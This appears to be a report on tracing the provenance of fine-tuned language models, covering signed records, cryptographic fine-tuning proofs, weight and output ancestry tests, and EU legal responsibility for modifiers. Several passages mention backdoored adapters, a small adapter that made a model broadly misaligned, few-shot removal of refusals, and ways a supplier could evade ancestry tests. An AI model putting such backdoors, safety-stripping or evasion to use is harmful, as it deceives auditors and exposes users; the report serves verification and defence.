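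A record format is useful only if its fields are filled in. Ajibode and colleagues trained a program to predict missing entries from a model's configuration file and tags, which increased the number of chains with a known method at each step from 31,795 to 131,788. The predictions could help with surveying a whole site or suggesting values to an uploader. An organisation should mark predicted values in its own record as guesses until someone has checked them.

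The SPDX and CycloneDX formats also describe a model's lineage without cryptographic verification, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft proposes a signed statement for each stage, from the training data to the model's answers, with each statement referring to the one before. It is an individual proposal, not a standard.

### If the signer is wrong or dishonest

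A signature can be valid even if the record is false. Suppose a contractor trains the clinic's adapter on Heron 2.0 by mistake, writes "2.1" in the record and signs the folder. Every check will pass, because the files haven't changed since the contractor signed them. They will also pass if the contractor deliberately leaves a dataset off the list or plants a backdoor before signing. Anyone who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures until somebody notices the theft.

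A matching hash of the training data proves that an auditor has received the listed dataset, but not that the contractor trained on it. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac of OpenAI, who leads the foundation's AI working group, notes that people also can't inspect a model's weights for malicious code as they can a normal software package. Some detectors find simple backdoors in adapters from the weights alone, but a signature provides no evidence of whether an adapter contains a backdoor.

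The clinic can avoid relying on one signer by downloading the base model and computing its hash itself, having someone other than the contractor run and sign the tests, and occasionally asking an outside engineer to repeat a training run from the record. If the repeated run produces a model that behaves very differently, that would be a good reason to doubt the list of training data.

### Proofs that an update stays within a limit

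A customer can't check a model's weights if the supplier refuses to hand them over. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes a cryptographic proof for this case. The proof shows that a tuned model differs from its base only within a declared limit, without revealing either set of weights. The limit can apply to the update's size, its rank, or the number of parameters it changes (its sparsity).

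The base developer and the supplier each publish a cryptographic commitment to their weights, which fixes the weights' values without revealing them. The supplier then proves a statement about the difference between the two sets of weights.

For rank, the method turns each matrix into a polynomial in X and Y. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. An update with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) becomes

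1 + 2Y + 2X + 4XY = (1 + 2X)(1 + 2Y)

Every rank-1 update splits in this way into a polynomial in X times a polynomial in Y. An update of rank r is a sum of r such products. The supplier commits to the factors, the customer picks a random point, and the supplier reveals the values at that point. At X = 3 and Y = 5, the factors give 7 × 11 = 77, and the left side gives 1 + 10 + 6 + 60 = 77.

If the real update had a higher rank than the supplier declared, no choice of r products could match its polynomial everywhere. The two sides could still agree at the chosen point by luck, but this is extremely unlikely because the point comes from a very large range of numbers. Shang and Chen report that, with a rank limit of 8, the check caught violations with probability above 0.99999.

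The sparsity proof uses a similar method. The supplier commits to a hidden list of changes, and the customer supplies a random multiplier for every parameter. The weighted sum of the listed changes must equal the weighted difference between the two models. A change missing from the list would almost certainly break the equality.

The size proof is less convincing. It gives every entry of the update a random plus or minus sign, adds them up and checks that the total is below a threshold, then repeats this m times. Larger updates tend to produce larger totals. For a size limit ε and an error probability δ, the threshold is

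ε√(2 ln(2m/δ))

Shang and Chen write that this catches any update more than 10% over the limit, with δ below about one in a billion. But at that δ, the threshold is between seven and eight times ε for 100 to 10,000 repetitions. An update 10% over the limit would typically give totals of around 1.1ε, so it should nearly always pass. By their formula, the proof seems to catch only updates several times over the limit.

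Rounding could cause the opposite problem for the rank proof, making an honest supplier fail a strict test. When someone merges an adapter into 16-bit weights, each entry is rounded separately, so the difference between the two files is no longer exactly low-rank. Having the proof cover the adapter before the merge would avoid this.

### The cost of a proof and its limits

Shang and Chen's prototype took 8.2 minutes on one A100 GPU to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. The proof was 3.8 megabytes and took about 0.3 seconds to check. A general-purpose proof of the same facts would exceed a gigabyte. Shang and Chen describe models of 70 billion parameters or more as an engineering challenge. The proofs can form a chain, one for each round of fine-tuning, so that a failure at one step invalidates every later model.

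These requirements are low enough for a supplier to produce a proof with each release. The clinic doesn't need one for its own adapter, because anyone with both sets of weights can subtract them and measure the difference. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service are more likely to use a proof, but they would have to trust that the service is running the model in the envelope. Sharif notes that no production system signs individual answers in a way that ties them to a model version.

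Shang and Chen acknowledge that a small permitted difference does not establish safe behaviour. They argue that limits should still make an attacker's work harder, because attacks usually need larger or higher-rank changes than ordinary fine-tuning does. The evidence from adapters gives little support for this. A single rank-1 adapter trained on bad medical advice made a model broadly misaligned, and it would pass a rank-8 limit. If a supplier gave the clinic a valid proof for such a model, the clinic would still have to run every test in its record.

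## Establishing a model's ancestry from its weights or outputs

Records, signatures and proofs all depend on someone's cooperation. Suppose the clinic buys a letter-writing model from a company that claims to have trained it from scratch, but suspects it is a modified copy of an open-weight model whose licence forbids resale. The hashes won't match, because any fine-tuning changes them, and a declared parent link contains only what the uploader chose to enter, but the clinic can still compare the two models directly.

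### Inherited weights and copied behaviour

Two models share weight ancestry when one inherits weights from the other or both inherit from a common source. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, copies behaviour without copying weights. DeepSeek made its R1 distillations by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its larger R1 model. The Qwen-based ones inherit their weights from Qwen and some of their behaviour from R1, so a test of weights should link them to Qwen and not to R1.

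Researchers disagree about whether distillation counts as ancestry. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as independent of its teacher if the model started from its own random weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) counts distilled models as relatives of their teachers, as does *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report from Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour. Linking a distilled model to its teacher can therefore count as a correct result in one paper and a false alarm in another, which makes their error rates hard to compare.

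The better definition depends on the purpose. For a licence on a set of weights, the main question is who copied them. Someone worried about subliminal learning also needs to know which model generated the training data.

### Comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself

Zhu and colleagues test the hypothesis that two models started from independent random weights. Each layer of a language model has thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number from the layer's input. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the model's output. The random starting weights determine the order of the units, and the usual training methods treat every position alike, so training was just as likely to produce a copy of the model with its units shuffled as the original.

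Fine-tuning keeps the order. If model B comes from model A, unit 17 in B still resembles unit 17 in A, and shuffling A destroys the match. If the models are independent, A's original order fits B no better than a shuffled order does. The test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar the weights of A and B are.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units at random and measure how similar the copy is to B.
3. Repeat this to get T shuffled copies.
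4. Rank the original among the copies. If it is more similar to B than all of them, the p-value is 1/(T + 1).

The p-value is the probability of a match at least this good if the models are independent. It is exact, but with 99 copies it can't be lower than 0.01. A p-value of one in a million would take 999,999 copies. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in A with a similar unit in B and checks how closely the pairing follows the original order. For independent models the pairing is effectively random, so a standard formula gives the p-value without any copies. The test combines the p-values from all the layers.

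Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama 7B's architecture. Of these pairs, 69 were related, and the faster version of the test gave negligible p-values for all of them. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model whose further training amounted to 37.5% of Llama 2's original training. Merging a LoRA adapter usually changes a model's weights much less than that, so the resulting model should be easier to trace. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B, with a p-value too small for the software to represent. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained separately, gave a p-value of 0.57.

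A low p-value is good evidence against independence even if B's supplier is dishonest, because its validity depends only on assumptions about how A's developer trained A. A high p-value is much weaker evidence of independence, because a supplier can fine-tune A and then defeat the test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's output.

Similar behaviour was a poor guide to ancestry in the same experiments. Llama 2's next-token probabilities were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2.

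### Disguised and pruned models

Zhu and colleagues also have a version that works even if someone has shuffled a model's hidden units. In most current models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and the model multiplies the two results, so anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets together. The test runs both models on the same text and matches one model's units to the other's twice, once for each set of weights. In related models the two matchings agree, whatever order the units are in.

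This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results for 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It also showed no sign of systematic false positives for two OLMo models trained on the same data from different starting weights. The lowest of the 16 results, from four tests at each of four training stages, was 0.027, about what chance would produce.

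To simulate someone determined to hide a model's origin, the team took Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and replaced the hidden units of one layer at a time with new ones trained from scratch to reproduce the old layer's output. The test still linked every replaced layer to Llama 2. The new units had inherited no weights, so closely imitating a single layer's output apparently recreates much of its internal structure. The distinction between copied weights and copied behaviour is therefore less sharp than the definitions suggest.

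The test can also compare individual layers. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (removing parts of) Llama 3.1 8B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers the smaller model's 28 layers probably came from.

### The centred residual signature

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use the weights alone, without running either model. In a residual block, the model adds the block's output to its input, so the block only has to learn a correction. One matrix, W_in, carries the input to the hidden units, and another, W_out, carries the result back. The method multiplies them:

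M = W_out W_in

Shuffling the hidden units does not change M, because the change to W_in cancels the change to W_out. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves M unchanged.

Training gives M a strong component along the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Independently trained models share this component, so the method removes it:

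R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of rows. Suppose one model's M has rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), and an unrelated model's has rows (−2, 0) and (1, −2). If we treat each matrix as a list of four numbers, their cosine similarity is 0.80, because both have large negative values on the diagonal. The average diagonal entry is −2 in both. Subtracting it from each diagonal entry leaves (−1, 1) and (0, 1) for the first model and (0, 0) and (1, 0) for the second, which reduces their cosine similarity to 0.

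The lineage score is the average of these similarities over matching blocks. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Removing the shared component matters less in real models than in this example. It reduced the average similarity between independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015, but the score perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs even without this step.

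Thakur and Khoury ran most of their controlled tests on small networks other than language models, but they also trained language models of about 30 million parameters. With a rank-8 adapter merged in, these scored at least 0.996 against their bases. Quantised models scored 0.999, and models with up to 70% of their weights set to zero scored at least 0.855. Distilled models scored about 0.002, in the same range as independent models.

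Shuffling didn't change the score of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models either, while a direct comparison of their weights lost more than 93% of its signal. But Thakur and Khoury were able to lower the score of a small network, not a language model, to the level of an unrelated model by adjusting its weights for that purpose. This raised the network's error by only 1.5%, which a supplier trying to hide a model's ancestry might accept.

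### Why 0.05 takes 19 unrelated models

A score of 0.3 means little until one knows what unrelated models score. To calibrate the test, one compares the reference model A with n independently trained models of the same depth and width, then compares A with the suspect B. If k of the n models score at least as high as B does, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

If B is also independent of A, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of n + 1 scores, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of coming first. With seven comparison models, the p-value can't be lower than 1/8, or 0.125, however high B scores. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 comparison models, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

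Thakur and Khoury compared public relatives of Llama 2 7B with seven independent models. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336, while the highest-scoring independent model reached 0.0004. CodeLlama's score is over 800 times that, which leaves little practical doubt that it is related to Llama 2. But with only seven independent models for calibration, the formal p-value is still 0.125, so these results can't be reported as significant at the 5% level.

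Finding 19 suitable models may be impossible. Ten fine-tuned versions of Mistral count as one because they aren't independent, and an unusual design may have no independently trained counterparts. The shuffling test avoids this problem by making its own comparison copies, so it is the better choice for a dispute over an undisguised model.

### When only the outputs are available

If the supplier offers the model only as a hosted service, the clinic has no weights to compare. It can still give that model and its suspected ancestor the same prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. Nikolic and others proposed this test in 2025, using models known to be unrelated as controls.

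The result depends heavily on how the prompts are formatted. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, next-token agreement separated related from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.988. When they used each model's recommended format, so that some prompts went through a chat template and others didn't, the AUC fell to 0.556, barely better than guessing. A hosted service usually adds a template or system prompt that the customer can't see.

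Zhang and colleagues' own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions to get around this. It starts with 3,000 questions and keeps 40 that the source model answers wrongly but confidently, choosing the same answer whatever order the options are in. Selection also favours questions where an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer. Shared mistakes are better evidence of ancestry than shared correct answers, which any good model might give. On the selected questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer as its base model on 39 of 40, while Qwen3-1.7B, which they class as unrelated, matched that base model on 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

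Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, and got an AUC of 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones. That is good enough to follow up a specific suspicion but less suited to a search, because comparing a suspect with 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false matches. The test also assumes that the supplier isn't trying to evade it. Its questions come from a public benchmark, so a supplier could train the model to answer them differently.

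*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the 20 tokens that each model ranks highest after each of 250 prompts. The similarity score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Across 32 models, this score distinguished same-family pairs from other pairs with an AUC of about 0.86 using tokens read from a late layer, and 0.90 using the final output.

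Their results show that common training data can look like common ancestry. Pythia models of different sizes, which share training data but no weights, had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models fine-tuned from a shared base and 0.22 for pairs with no known relationship. The first two averages come from only three pairs each.

For the five R1 distillations tested, the true base was always among the two closest matches but came first only once. With the true base removed from the candidates, another model from the same developer came first every time. The closest match can therefore suggest a model's family, but it isn't enough to identify its parent.

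### Sets of possible ancestors

A model can also have several ancestors, through a chain of fine-tuning or a merge. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of likely ancestors instead of a single match:

1. Measure how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's over many prompts.
2. Test whether the closest candidate stands out, by shuffling the distances among the candidates 1,000 times.
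3. If it does, move it to the set and repeat with the remaining candidates. Stop when none stands out.

The user chooses a confidence level, such as 95%. With enough prompts, the set should contain every true ancestor among the candidates at least that often. Qiu and colleagues tested this on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of tests and averaged 2.1 members. The default is 100,000 prompts, and with fewer, coverage sometimes fell below the chosen level.

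This guarantee limits how often ancestors are missed, but a model in the set may still not be an ancestor. The procedure tests only whether a candidate is unusually close compared with the other candidates. If the true parent isn't among them, a sibling could stand out instead. If all the candidates are equally close relatives, none will stand out and the set will be empty.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest using a high p-value as a "non-infringement score". This is risky because a test can produce a high p-value simply by using too few prompts. A supplier who wanted to look innocent would have a reason to run a weak test.

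### Which changes each method can handle

The table covers the methods with the most evidence. "Distillation" here means training a student on another model's outputs without starting from that model's weights.

| Change to the model | Independence tests | Centred signature | Stemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging a LoRA adapter | Should detect it; much heavier fine-tuning detected | Detected | Adapted models included in the benchmark |
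| Quantisation | No separate result | Detected at 8 and 6 bits | Included in the benchmark |
| Pruning | Robust version detects it, even with fewer layers or units | Detected if the model keeps its shape | Not tested |
| Merging several models | Robust version can find shared parts; weight averaging not tested | Score follows the share inherited, in small networks | Included in the benchmark |
| Deliberate disguise | Shuffling defeats the exact test but not the robust one | Resists shuffling and rescaling; a targeted attack worked on a small network | Not tested |
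| Distillation | Treated as independent | Scores near zero | Treated as related |

TokenPrint remained fairly stable under quantisation. A model's similarity to its 8-bit version was 0.92, and to its 4-bit version 0.82 to 0.85. The highest similarity between two different models was 0.81, for Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version, so the method barely separates a 4-bit copy of a model from a closely related model.

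### Parent, child or sibling

A lineage score between models A and B is the same whichever came first, so a high score may mean that B descends from A, that A descends from B, or that both descend from a third model. The independence tests can't distinguish these cases either. A licence dispute usually depends on which case is true, so the clinic would also need dated evidence, such as an archived release or an old signature.

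In November 2026, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues tried to recover whole family trees of models, including which model descends from which, without the weights (*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*). Their method needs the probability that each model assigns to a given text, which some hosted services provide. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to the training examples, and its descendants tend to keep the increase.

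For every ordered pair of models, the method calculates how much the average log-probability rises or falls on examples from each known task. Between a parent and its child, it should rise on one task and stay about the same on the rest. The score for f as the parent of m is

s(f → m) = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δ_min|)

where δ₍₁₎ and δ₍₂₎ are the largest and second-largest changes and δ_min is the lowest. Suppose someone trains model A from a root model on mathematics, which adds 0.6 on that task, and then trains B from A on summaries, which adds 0.4. A third task, translation, doesn't change. From A to B the changes are 0, 0.4 and 0, so A scores 0.4 as B's parent. From the root to B they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the root scores 0.2. In the wrong direction, from B to A, they are 0, −0.4 and 0, and the score is −0.4.

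TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score. TRACE-Set instead works out the tasks in each model's line of descent and looks for a parent with one fewer task. Ogawa and colleagues tested both on 25 trees of seven or nine models, all fine-tuned with LoRA. The table gives the share of models for which each method found the correct parent.

| Method | With the training examples | With similar examples |
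|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 83.7% | 50.0% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Similarity of outputs | 62.0% | 50.7% |
| Naming the root as every parent | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Without the original training examples, the best method gets the parent wrong almost half the time. On the trees built from Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE-Edge was right only 23.3% of the time without them, which is worse than always naming the root as the parent.

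These tests were also easier than real cases. The researchers knew every fine-tuning task, had every model in the family and excluded merges, whereas public family trees can be far deeper and have many undeclared links. Access to the weights helps a great deal. Ogawa and colleagues recovered every parent-child link in every tree, though not its direction, by connecting the models by the distance between their weights. An earlier method, MoTHer, also infers the direction from the shape of the we 
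ights' distribution.

### Identifying the base of an adapter file

If the clinic receives only a 17-megabyte adapter with an empty base-model field, the dimensions of the adapter's matrices rule out most base models. But they can't distinguish Llama 3 from Llama 3.1, whose matrices have the same dimensions.

The weight tests don't help with an adapter alone, because they compare two complete models. If the clinic attached the adapter to a candidate base and tested the result, nearly all of the combined model's weights would come from that base, so every candidate would look like the parent.

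An adapter file probably contains some trace of its base. The base weights influence the gradients that shape the adapter, and an adapter that modifies the hidden units follows the base model's ordering of them, which a shuffling test might use. An adapter trained with PiSSA should be easier to trace, since PiSSA starts from the base matrix's strongest directions. There seems to be no published test of either idea, so it's unclear how often they would work.

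For now, the clinic could attach the adapter to each plausible base and measure how well each combination predicts examples of the adapter's task. The right base should usually do best, but neighbouring versions may score too similarly to tell apart. An adapter file alone can narrow the search to models of one shape, but no established method identifies the exact version from it. Merging the adapter into its base makes the adapter harder to examine but the base easier to trace, because the complete weights are available.

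### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

Companies that download open models rarely keep records of later changes, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). Cisco's toolkit, released in April 2026, verifies lineage by combining five comparisons of two models' weights into a score from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.70, it misclassified 4 of 111 pairs in a benchmark that included merged LoRA adapters and quantised models. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary.

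The toolkit ignores tokenizer similarity when assessing ancestry, because unrelated models often share a tokenizer. However, it can classify two models as related from their architecture alone, before loading any weights. This shortcut seems unwise, since OpenLLaMA has the same architecture as Llama but was trained separately. The weight comparison is worth running as well.

In August 2026, Chang and colleagues used the toolkit to examine whether a model's origins remain detectable after another company has trained and renamed it. They studied NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which start from the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. NVIDIA's documentation states this openly, and the study tested whether the methods could have found the connection without that disclosure.

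Two methods were used to count how many of the models most similar to each Nemotron model were from the Qwen family. Cisco's method compared weights and counted Qwen models among the 15 closest in a catalogue of 184. VAIL's method compared behaviour and counted them among the 100 closest in a catalogue of 1,159.

| Nemotron models by origin | Qwen share, by weights | Qwen share, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
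| Qwen weights | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. It helps to use both because they can give different results. In the middle row, models with NVIDIA's own weights were no closer to Qwen than average when compared by weights, but were closer when compared by behaviour. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference. Chang and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes, such as the different catalogues.

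The evidence for any single model is much weaker. When models were compared by their weights, Nemotron models built on Qwen had an average of about three Qwen models among their 15 closest, compared with about two expected by chance, and some had only one. A buyer couldn't establish one model's origin from those counts. If the buyer suspected a particular parent and had both sets of weights, an independence test would give a much clearer answer.

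## Who is legally responsible for an adapted model

Tracing an adapted model to its parent shows whose weights it contains, but not who is legally responsible for what it does. In the European Union, responsibility depends on which rule applies, and a company with no duties under one rule can have heavy duties under another. The AI Act has one rule for companies that modify a general-purpose model and another for companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring. The revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays compensation when a product injures someone.

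### The one-third threshold

The AI Act puts most duties for a model on its provider, the company that develops the model (or has it developed) and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act's nearest term for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model". The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier, an organisation that alters someone else's model, becomes the provider of the altered model.

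The European Commission, which enforces this part of the EU AI Act through its AI Office, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

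A significant change is hard to measure, so the Commission added an indicative criterion. A modifier counts as the provider if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Modifiers often can't find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model. In that case, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. These values are usually stricter than the real threshold, because most models in each group took more computing power than the group's minimum.

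The test appears unchanged since then. The European Commission repeats it on its AI Act Service Desk website and warns that its approach may change with technology and the market. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the criteria it describes match the 2025 text.

### A worked example

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore used about

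6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

Suppose the insurer trains its adapter on 30 million tokens of claims letters. By the same formula, this takes at most 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and somewhat fewer with LoRA, which skips part of the calculation for frozen weights. The threshold is over 100,000 times higher, and reaching it would take 5 trillion tokens, or ten billion 500-token letters. The fallback value is lower, but still about 23,000 times the compute used to train the adapter.

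According to the Service Desk, the computation used to generate private training data also counts, but the computation used to train the generating model does not. If the insurer used the same 8-billion-parameter model to write 10,000 of those letters, this would add about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 6%.

### What the threshold misses

The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Computing power has advantages as a test because a company can estimate it before training and it doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power, so a fixed threshold would have treated models of different sizes unequally.

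Computing power, however, is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter greatly improved a model's performance in mathematics. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, drawing on their experience as compliance professionals. They add that modifiers may be unable to estimate the original computing power without the developer's help.

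A small modification could still make a company a provider, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A company with a small adapter can reasonably rely on that.

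Even the wider test may not cover a loss of safety training. A model that stops refusing harmful requests is no more general than before, and arguably no more capable. Its systemic risk matters only if it is among the most advanced models. An 8-billion-parameter model could therefore stop refusing most harmful requests without undergoing a "significant change" in the Commission's sense.

A relative threshold also allows very large modifications of very large models. If a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a modifier could use another 1.5 × 10²⁵ and stay below a third of the original compute. The modification alone would exceed the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. Because the criterion compares one modification with the original model, it seems that several companies could modify a model in turn, each staying under a third, while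 their combined compute went well over it.

### Duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold

A modifier that becomes a provider normally has to document only the modification. It adds its changes and new data sources to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

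Models with systemic risk are an exception. A modifier who crosses the threshold with such a model must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for these models, including evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights from theft.

With a hosted fine-tuning service, it can be unclear who the modifier is. The Commission decides this case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be important. The service usually keeps the weights, so the customer who chose the training data may not count as the modifier. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, even if the developer sells it under a new name.

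Most modifiers stay below the threshold and depend on the original developer's documentation, which they may not get. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to write documentation for companies that build on their models, although they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify for this exemption, a model's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission lists a limit on the number of users as an example of a disqualifying term. Meta's Llama licences contain such a limit, so the exemption should not apply to those models.

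Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025, which include Llama 3.1 and many other popular base models. Endal and colleagues point out that it's unclear how someone who substantially modifies one of these models should meet their own duties in the meantime.

### Adapting a model for a high-risk use

The AI Act regulates AI systems separately from models. A system is a model with whatever else it needs to be usable, such as an interface. Systems count as high-risk if their use can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan.

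A company that builds a high-risk system from downloaded weights is the system's provider because it developed the system. Under Article 25, a company that takes over someone else's system becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of one that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

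A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the system's original assessment and affects either the system's purpose or its compliance with the high-risk requirements. The amount of computing power used does not matter. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses prompts to make it rank job applicants. Although the company trains nothing, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose.

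The table applies both rules to some invented cases, all using the 8-billion-parameter model.

| What the organisation does | Provider of the model? | Provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer trains an adapter to draft claims letters | No | Probably not |
| A bank trains an adapter of the same size to assess loan applicants | No | Yes |
| A recruiter uses only prompts to rank job applicants | No | Yes |
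| A company trains the model on 6 trillion more tokens and publishes it for general use | Yes | No, if it excludes high-risk uses |

The bank's duties are much heavier than those of an ordinary model provider. It has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, arrange human oversight and assess the system before using it. These duties would apply to a credit-risk assistant like the one Seth and colleagues trained, whose adapter would be far too small to reach the one-third threshold.

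These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Mayer Brown, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. Systems in service before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A company that deploys a high-risk system in 2027 could therefore bring it under the rules by retraining it later.

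Some cases are hard to classify. Schnurr considers a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, which HR staff then use to summarise CVs or compare candidates. Nobody designed the assistant for hiring, and there is no earlier assessment to compare its new use with. If a low level of such use were enough to make a company the provider of a high-risk system, many ordinary employers would become providers.

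Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, according to Mayer Brown, high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the developer presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude them. The insurer should therefore state in writing that its letter-writing model is not for deciding claims or setting premiums, and make sure staff follow this.

Providers can have duties even when their system isn't high-risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a company that lightly fine-tunes a model for a customer chatbot under its own brand. The company is the provider of the chatbot system but not of the model. Since August 2026, providers of new chatbots have had to make sure that users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.

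### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Commission states in its guidelines that they do not apply to liability law. A modifier below the one-third threshold may therefore still have to compensate someone its model injures.

The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

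Under the directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product-safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing hazard or increases the risk. A small adapter could meet both conditions. A modifier might argue that the one-third threshold is the relevant safety rule, but the Commission's statement about liability weakens that argument.

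Suppose the clinic's adapted model writes the wrong dose in a letter, the doctor misses it and the patient is harmed. A modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This is difficult with a LoRA adapter, because each matrix it adjusts changes the input to every later layer. If the clinic kept the base model, it could at least run the same notes through both versions and check whether the base model makes the same mistake.

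Missing records can also count against a company. If the injured person has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss alone, so an applicant unfairly refused a loan by the bank's model would need to rely on other laws. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a faulty adapter for free and a company builds it into a commercial product, the injured person can generally claim against the company but not the hobbyist.

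Developers can use contracts to pass some of these costs on. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests licence terms that restrict how customers may fine-tune a model or require them to reimburse the developer for fines caused by the customers' breaches. Such terms are easier to use with commercial models. A developer who adds them to an open-source licence could lose the exemption from the documentation duties, because people could no longer modify the model freely. A contract also can't limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive.

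### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

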